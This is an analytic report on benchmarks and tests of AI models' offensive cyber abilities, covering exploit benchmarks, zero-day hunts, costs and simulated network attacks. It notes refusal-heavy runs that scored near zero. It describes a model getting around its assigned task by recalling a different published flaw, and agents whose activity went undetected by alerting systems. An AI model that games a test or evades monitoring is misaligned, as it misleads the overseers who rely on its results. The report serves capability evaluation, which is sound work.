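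### Scores on flaws that are already public

CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model reads a description and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. In June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, scored 85.6%, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

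Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure the distance between the two. They took 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and divided exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers:

- running the faulty code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining limited control over memory inside the engine
- escaping the engine's internal sandbox to reach the rest of the program's memory
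- taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice

The engine's usual defences stay on. An automatic grader checks most of the capabilities by setting a random challenge, such as reading a secret value from memory, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. Lee and Brumley also blocked two ways of cheating they had found in early prototypes.

Each of nine models had three attempts per flaw, of up to 300 turns each, and a capability counted if the model achieved it in any attempt. Almost every model reached the faulty code nearly every time. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the engine on 13, but never ran its own code. Mythos Preview triggered 37, gained control inside the engine on 35 and ran its own code on 18. A test that counted only triggered flaws would have made the two models look fairly similar.

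Four months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100% on the benchmark, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards.

Models can still improve substantially on ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 898 flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Its creators did not select only flaws that let an attacker run code, and they told Epoch AI that an estimated 60% to 70% do in the default setting, with standard defences off. If OpenAI used that setting, Astra's 42.4% is about two thirds of the highest achievable score. SEC-bench Pro leaves less room for improvement, as Astra scored 85.4%. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes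 it as a test of reproducing vulnerabilities over long tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | crash a program through a described flaw | 81.8% (GPT-5.5) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| ExploitBench | get from a known V8 flaw to running code | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | the same, with recent flaws | 5.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
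| ExploitGym | turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 30.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SEC-bench Pro | reproduce known vulnerabilities | 79.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 85.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why a high score can mislead

Benchmarks run out of hard tasks, often before any model reaches 100%. Epoch AI considers Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning scores are about as high as they can usefully go. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Anthropic reports that leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any crash counts, so some of the remaining failures probably come from triggering the wrong flaw. When scores are close to the maximum, models with very different abilities can score within a few points of each other. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

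Epoch AI tried to get around the problem by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index could distinguish the two models because it included newer tests such as ExploitBench. Astra now has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so an index built from the same tests would be less able to distinguish the next model.

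Contamination is a separate problem for benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities. Once a vulnerability is public, its patch, the developers' discussion and sometimes a working exploit can end up in a model's training data, so the model may partly remember the answer. OpenAI acknowledged this concern and built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, both far below their scores on the original.

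Memorisation may explain part of that drop, but the newer flaws could also be harder. The scoring may differ too, since OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code, whereas the original benchmark can give credit for lower tiers. The 39.0% is still better evidence of skill than the 100%, because the model had much less chance to read about the answers. The improvement between the two models is also bigger on the recent flaws, where Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with less than 1.3 times as high on the old ones.

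Testers can check for memorisation by removing the material a model needs to work out the answer. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate*, using a public test in which models investigate a recorded attack. Some models gave a substantial share of the correct answers even without tools to search the records. Private tasks avoid this problem, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes.

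Even a private task built on a known flaw guarantees that there is something to find. ExploitBench also gives the model the patch, which marks the faulty lines, and researchers know or strongly suspect that each of its 41 flaws can let an attacker run code. Someone searching unfamiliar software has none of these assurances. They may spend weeks on code with no useful flaw and must decide when to give up. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, finds that even newer benchmarks with several machines and some defences are built around specific known vulnerabilities.

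This help is realistic, though, for one common kind of attack, in which attackers read a newly published patch and try to write an exploit before everyone has installed it. ExploitBench tests that skill fairly directly, so the rise in scores is a good reason to install patches sooner. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about wide access to models like Mythos. But the test covers only the JavaScript engine, which Lee and Brumley run as a standalone program. Chrome puts a further sandbox around the process that handles a web page, and an attacker would normally have to escape it to take over the computer.

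### What a success costs

A cost-aware score counts only a model's successes within a stated budget. Kassianik and colleagues ran models on a 39-challenge version of Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then recalculated the results for lower limits by counting only the successes whose cost fell within each limit.

GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges at $1.16 per solve. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, did better on both measures, solving 86.4% at $1.45. With a spending limit of $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Flash would still have solved 76.1%, at $1.03 each. With the extra spending, it solved about four more challenges at roughly $4.60 each, more than four times the average under the limit. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer to stop at the lower limit and try another target.

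The price per success can mislead on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest in the study, at $0.42, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. These prices also cover only tokens, not servers or anyone's time.

An attempt on ExploitBench costs more, but still a modest $204 on average with Mythos Preview. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which the model ran its own code. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for any of these flaws. The comparison is rough, because Lee and Brumley gave the model the patches and a test environment, but it suggests that the price of running the model would deter few serious attackers.

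Spending more helps with some tasks more than others. On the test of investigating a recorded attack, doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success on this test depends more on choosing the right searches than on extra reasoning. The relationship between spending and scores on puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to stages of an attack that, like this investigation, involve sorting through a lot of information.

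### When the scores are too low

The same tests can also underestimate a model, and refusals have the largest effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals left it with 9.4% on Cybench, while Luna, another model in the same family, scored 79.5%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools and scored zero. Kassianik and colleagues attribute that zero to Fable's safeguards and don't treat it as evidence that it lacks the ability. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench with safeguards off, which is much better evidence of its ability than its Cybench score.

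Changing the scaffold can raise or lower a score. Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with automatic reminders to the model, such as to submit its work or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed more often. When GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, it exploited one flaw to run its own code, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. Even with these changes, both models remained far behind Mythos Preview.

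The number of attempts also matters. The paper reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws when it had reminders, but the project's online leaderboard listed 21, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Lee and Brumley ran Anthropic's models five times per flaw and counted only three of the runs in the paper, which may explain the difference. Allowing more turns per attempt would probably have helped less than allowing more attempts, because the weaker models got stuck at many different points, often with plenty of turns left.

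Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam, an open-weight model, on 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the one expert challenge. The two strongest open-weight models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Reflection cautions that the challenges don't test persistence, large-scale discovery of new vulnerabilities or attacks on hardened real systems, so "strong performance is necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift."

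Reflection nevertheless relied partly on Beam's weak results when it rated the model's cyber risk as limited. It tested Beam with a scaffold that wasn't tuned for security work, and it concedes that a better one could raise the score materially, but it judged that the gain wouldn't make Beam an autonomous attacker. That may be right, but anyone can now download Beam and build a better scaffold, and Reflection can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

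## Finding zero-days in real software

A test built on known vulnerabilities can reward memory. In one ExploitBench run, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the description and patch for a flaw in the V8 engine, but the model failed to write a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its own code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Searching for zero-days in current software avoids this problem because a model can't recall a flaw that nobody has found, but the results are much harder to score.

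### Scoring without an answer key

If testers plant ten flaws in a program and a model finds seven, they know it found 70% of them. They can't calculate that share for a program as its developers released it, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Seven could be most of them or a small fraction. A model's failure is also ambiguous, because the program may contain no flaw that would let the model do what the testers asked.

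Someone also has to check every flaw found. It may already be public. The faulty code may never run in typical deployments, or outside input may never reach it. Even a flaw that an attacker can reach may only crash the program. *FrontierCyber*, the security company Irregular's account of its own benchmark, gives similar reasons for treating the discovery of a vulnerability and the demonstration of an attack as different results.

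A discovery can be only partly new. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that researchers had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but could not produce a working one. According to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026), people largely forgot the problem until August 2026, when researchers using new AI models found a way to exploit it. A tester would have to decide whether to credit the models with a discovery or with making an old idea work.

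Searching for flaws in real software is also a poor way to compare models. Irregular points out that the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck. Once a flaw is disclosed, the same search is no longer a fair test of another model.

### Planted and real flaws in one competition

The US defence research agency DARPA dealt with part of this problem by planting flaws in real software that might also contain unplanted ones. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems from seven teams searched open-source projects for about 143 hours with no human help and tried to patch the flaws they found. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on old vulnerabilities, so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training. Eight of the 48 scored projects had no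 planted flaws and were included only so that the systems could look for real ones.

Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, which made the rate 77%, and corrected the number after a review.

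The teams also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, one of which the project's maintainers found and fixed independently. The detection rate for real flaws is unknown, and the 86% for planted flaws is a poor guide to it, because real flaws have survived the maintainers' existing checks and may be harder to find. The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them could do.

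DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies offer for reports of flaws. This comparison makes finding a flaw with the AI systems look cheaper than it was. According to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the average cost of any success, including a patch, a correct judgement on someone else's bug report, or a bundle that links several results. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models. Dividing that by the 18 real flaws gives about $20,000 each, which is too high because the same money also paid for finding planted flaws and writing patches. Dividing it by all 72 flaws gives about $5,000 each. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers, who worked for up to two years to build the systems.

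The standard of proof was also fairly low. The organisers supplied small programs that feed input into each project, and a team proved a flaw by using them to send an input that made the project crash or misbehave. As in CyberGym, a crash is much weaker evidence than a working exploit.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark requires models to do more than cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) reports that the company spent six months building the benchmark and published the first version of its design in June 2026. The targets are current phones, routers, databases, networks and other software and hardware that people use. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look.

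Each challenge specifies a system, a starting position and a goal. For example, the model may control an app with no special permissions on a real phone and have to copy a file that the app shouldn't be able to read. Irregular hides a secret value that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so a program can confirm success without anyone having to know in advance which flaw the model will use. Irregular can also calculate the share of goals the model reaches, whereas it can't calculate the share of a phone's flaws the model finds because the total is unknown.

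Because no one has solved most of these challenges before, Irregular has to predict how hard they are. It considers the programming language, how much of the code the model can read, how closely researchers have examined the system, how many steps an attack would probably take and how strong the defences are. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands, from Easy to Elite, and revises these ratings after seeing how models perform.

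A model sometimes finds a new flaw even when it fails the task. To detect this, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on the phone, because the phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed one of the browser's restrictions. Irregular records such partial progress separately from full solutions.

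Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular also estimated that, across all its tests, a successful solution with Astra would cost about a third as much as one with Sol if both models had the same price per token.

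The difficulty bands are less reliable than the totals. Both models solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate barely changed from Easy to Hard. If the difficulty predictions had been good, the rates would have fallen steadily. Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong, and recommends judging a model on the whole set. Failing all seven Elite challenges is weak evidence that a model can't solve challenges at that level, because a model that could solve a quarter of them would still fail all seven about 13% of the time ($0.75^7 \approx 0.13$).

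The 86 solutions shouldn't be counted as 86 zero-days. Some challenges require the model to work out how to exploit a known flaw in an old version of a program, and one new flaw might solve several challenges on the same system. Irregular says Astra found and exploited "multiple" zero-days that Sol had missed, and it describes three of Astra's finds in general terms.

The most serious of the three was in a widely used open-source database. Astra found a memory error and built an exploit that ran its own code with the database server's permissions. The exploit worked on several release lines, including the newest version at the time, and required only network access to a vulnerable server. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date mobile device to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. This breaks the device's rules but is much less damaging than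 the database exploit.

Astra also found a previously unknown flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and exploited it to run its own code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would normally also have to escape, so this result does not show that Astra could take over someone's computer through the browser.

Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems because it repeatedly found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. It adds that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, which have all their protections in place.

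### OpenAI's case for a Critical rating

OpenAI did report successes against hardened targets, and it used them to decide how dangerous Astra was. Its framework sets two conditions for a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, the level above "High". A model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world without human intervention.
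- It can devise and carry out new strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach this level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The main evidence comes from long tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used program, a working copy of the program and common research tools. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

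One target was a browser. After 29 hours Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

The other target was a hardened configuration of an operating system's kernel, the part that controls everything else. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several new flaws and used what it found to give an ordinary user account full control of the system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several flaws, whereas OpenAI's system card says the finished exploit used one.

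OpenAI also found zero-days in tests with other purposes. While working on the 20 known flaws in the newer version of ExploitBench, Astra found two unknown ones and used them in its attacks. Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges in the kinds of software OpenAI uses to run code, read files and control outgoing traffic. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. OpenAI says all but one of the flaws are zero-days.

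This evidence meets much of the condition about exploits. The flaws were new, the exploits worked, and the final browser attack succeeded against the version the public uses. Human involvement was slight, although a person noticed that the first browser lacked some protections and had Astra continue. An attacker would have learned this when the exploit failed on a real target.

The word "many" is harder to justify because the supervised tests covered only one browser and one operating system. Sandbox Bench adds more software, but OpenAI says its security does not depend on those components because stronger barriers surround them. Irregular tested Astra on a much wider range of systems, and Astra did not succeed against the fully hardened ones.

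The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of subagents. They may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI is withholding the names of the products until their makers can fix them, so outsiders can't yet judge how well protected the products were. For now, the claim about many hardened systems is an extrapolation from two strong results.

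OpenAI's summary for the public, *Safety overview* (2026), is slightly less demanding than the formal condition. It describes "many well-protected systems" and work "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower bar than no human intervention.

The published evidence fits the condition about entire attacks less well. To use a browser exploit, an attacker still has to choose a victim and get them to open the malicious page, and to use the kernel exploit, the attacker needs an account on the machine. Astra did well on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated multi-stage attacks, but barely better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks.

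The rating still seems reasonable as a precaution, because few researchers could run a separate supervised hunt on dozens of hardened products before every release. If OpenAI rated Astra too high, some defenders will face unnecessary restrictions, but too low a rating could have given attackers a tool for breaking into browsers and operating systems.

### A misconfigured cloud platform

A zero-day in a browser threatens everyone who uses it, but many weaknesses exist in only one organisation, because its engineers set up sound software unsafely. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for such mistakes in the institute's own research platform. The engineers worked on a separate copy with no real data, but its weaknesses also applied to the version in daily use. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted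 to reach other people's data.

AISI tried several frontier models and three ways of using them. In the first, a coding agent read the source code and reported problems. In the second, an autonomous agent probed the running system. In the third, a security researcher worked alongside the model, approved each action and followed up promising leads.

The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could exploit it in five sequential steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but doubted that a routine review would have found it. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the models cost less than £1,000 for the whole project.

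Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, but these reports were also the least reliable. Many problems were less serious than the model had claimed or could not be exploited in practice. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others weaknesses that another part of the code already handled. The engineers who knew the platform best had to sort through the reports, so this method needed the most human work, although it was the easiest to start.

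During the search, a basic commercial alerting system on the platform flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other identities.

This is strong evidence that current models can find unknown weaknesses in a real system at low cost. But AISI gave the agents a foothold inside the platform, and engineers who knew it well were on hand to judge the results. An outsider would first have to get in, and would find it harder to tell whether an attack path was real without trying it.

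### Thousands of reported flaws

Reports from the past year show discovery on a much larger scale. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations. Together they identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company. The article gives an estimate of 6,202 such flaws in open-source projects. That estimate may be too high, since AISI's engineers had to downgrade many reports that looked severe.

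*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Public vulnerability records are a poor measure of what AI has found, because they have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered. Cloud providers also often fix such flaws in their own services without publishing a record. Finds like AISI's misconfiguration tend to be missing from these totals.

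Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined which flaws AI finds and which ones attackers use. Half of the flaws that AI probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google was also less likely to give the AI-found flaws its lowest risk rating. The Google researchers think the main reason for these differences is that research programmes point AI agents at infrastructure and other sensitive software, where any flaw is more likely to be serious. The differences therefore don't necessarily mean that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws.

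Attackers use few of these flaws. Google saw them use 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, puts the historical rate at 5% or 6% in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). The two figures probably measure different things, since Google's leaves out flaws that attackers will start using later. Daniel also says that many AI reports describe flaws that aren't real, or flaws in software that is never exposed to the internet.

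### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can help a defender who has just fixed 58 flaws estimate how many are left. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In software, the overlap between two searches can be used to estimate the total number of flaws in a program.

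The numbers here are an invented illustration. Suppose that one search finds 40 flaws and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second search therefore found 12 of the 40 flaws on the first list, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are also about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. In general,

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100,$$

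where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the searches found $40 + 30 - 12 = 58$ different flaws, which leaves about 42. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With numbers this small, a standard correction gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation relies on the two searches being independent, but searches by similar AI models are not. The models learned from much of the same code and published reports, so they tend to find and miss the same flaws. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, but the models can recognise only 50 of them. One search finds 80% of those 50 and the other finds 60%, which again gives 40 and 30. About 24 flaws are on both lists, because both searches draw from the same 50. The formula gives $40 \times 30 / 24 = 50$. The searches found 46 different flaws in total, so the defender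 would conclude that only four remain, when the true number is 154.

Using models from different companies helps only if they miss different flaws. Two groups found the PHP flaws of October 2026, one with OpenAI's models and the other with Google's. This is a single case, and people guided both searches, but it shows that models from rival developers can lead researchers to the same flaws. Conversely, if two teams agree to search different halves of a program, they will find few flaws in common, and the estimate will be much too high.

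Researchers could test the method on the AI Cyber Challenge by estimating the number of planted flaws from the overlap between any two teams' finds, then comparing the estimate with the true total of 63. All seven teams missed the same nine planted flaws, which suggests that shared blind spots could be a real problem.

Not knowing the total number of flaws in a program matters more to a defender than to an attacker, who needs only one usable flaw. A defender who wants to use AI to clean up a program before attackers search it needs to know how many flaws are left, and an estimate that is too low would be falsely reassuring. Even if it was too low, an estimate of 50 would tell the defender roughly how many flaws an attacker with similar models could find, though an attacker with a better model could find more.

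### What to report about a search

Since the total is so uncertain, a sound test would report other measures of each search, such as the number of confirmed new flaws per dollar. The cost should include failed attempts and the people who check the results. AISI's £150 covers the model that found the five-step attack, while the £1,000 limit for the whole project also covers the models and methods that did worse. Neither figure includes wages. If an engineer spent a week checking the results, at a hypothetical cost of £2,000, the human work would cost at least twice as much as the tokens.

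A count of flaws also needs a measure of their severity, which should not come from the model that found them. One option is the price a company would pay for the report. Stanford CRFM's benchmark *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. A simple count would treat all 40 as equal, although the highest payment was about 3,000 times the lowest. Prices are an imperfect measure, because a small open-source project may be unable to pay for reports of flaws that threaten millions of users.

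Testers should also say what share of the flaws is usable with every normal protection switched on. Irregular did this for the browser case by stating that the sandbox was off. OpenAI's browser test gives a better comparison because it ran the attack on both a weaker version and the one people use. Astra needed 29 hours to break the weaker version and 41 hours in total to break the other.

Benchmarks should include false reports in their results and penalise them heavily. Zhang and colleagues describe how a team in the AI Cyber Challenge lost only about 6% of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, but a volunteer who maintains a popular program would find that error rate exhausting. Attackers suffer less from false reports because they can try each exploit on their own copy of the software and discard the ones that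 fail. A model that produces many false reports may therefore be much more useful to attackers than to defenders.

A test should also record how long defenders take to fix each flaw, since a zero-day loses much of its value to an attacker once people install the patch. Finding flaws faster does not necessarily shorten that time. Volunteers did much of the work on the PHP fixes, details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready, and the first patch did not cover older versions. Hendrix and Faler say that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws Mythos had found, and they link a series of outages at large organisations to rushed patching.

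Once a flaw is public, defenders also have to fix it before attackers exploit it. An AI research agent found a flaw in software that companies use for remote access, and Google saw attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure. A search that finds 100 flaws helps defenders most if they can fix them quickly. If the fixes take months, anyone with a similar model has those months to find the same flaws.

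## Multi-step attacks and coordination in simulated networks

A newly found flaw usually gets an attacker into one program or one machine. The rest of the attack is a series of steps that each depend on earlier ones, and a model that is good at each step separately can still fail to combine them.

In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI agents and 403 human teams. The AI teams did about as well as the human teams on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but far worse on the final challenges, which took several steps. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports these results, which came from Hack The Box as it was launching a product for testing AI agents. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the contest.

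### Why long chains are a separate ability

The earlier example was a 32-step attack that fails if any step fails. With a 95% success rate per step, it had a 19% chance of finishing. At 98%, the chance is 52%. A three-point improvement would look minor on a benchmark of single tasks, but it makes the whole attack 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

Second chances change the result even more. If an attack has $n$ steps, each try at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent gets $r$ independent tries per step, the whole attack succeeds with probability

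$$\left(1-(1-p)^r\right)^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and can't retry would finish a 32-step attack only about once in 1,300 attempts. With three tries per step, it would get through each step 99.2% of the time and finish the attack 77% of the time, more often than an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time but can't retry.

This only works if the tries are independent. Suppose a quarter of the 80% agent's failures come from a false belief that it never reconsiders, such as that a password works on a machine where it doesn't. Trying again never fixes these failures, which affect 5% of steps, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most 19% however many tries it gets. To recover, an agent has to notice that a step failed and work out why.

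Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and an attacker who is stuck can sometimes take another route. But the calculation explains how a model can score high on single tasks and low on long attacks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, to test long attacks directly. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on such simulations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Computing reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

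If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean that Mythos Preview got each step right about 96.3% of the time, and its failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. The reported average step count implies that they ended after about 18. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but this suggests that a few hard steps later in the attack caused most of the failures, though the average doesn't identify those steps.

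A month later, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% requires raising per-step reliability from about 96.3% to 98.4%. The newer checkpoint may also have been no better, because a model with a constant success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

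The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With only seven steps, a 30% success rate would correspond to about 84% per step, compared with 96% for The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a range is, since testers can split the same work into seven large steps or thirty small ones.

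Neither range was defended, and AISI did not penalise agents for setting off alerts, so a retry cost only tokens and time.

### A harder range with no planned route

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal.

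AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. It requires encryption or digital signatures on internal traffic, runs software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, and reserves one workstation for the most powerful accounts. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

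The models started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but they had no account on that network. They had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

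| Range | Route built in by AISI | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | none | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
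| Zero Energy | none | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | none | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours reported in several headlines was the time for the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost is below the $204 that Lee and Brumley paid on average for one attempt at a single browser flaw with Mythos Preview. None of these costs includes wages.

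Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The way the models worked was part of what surprised the institute. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In Zero Energy, the agents had to decide for themselves which lines of attack were worth pursuing, without a planned route to give them some assurance that each step had a solution.

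### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

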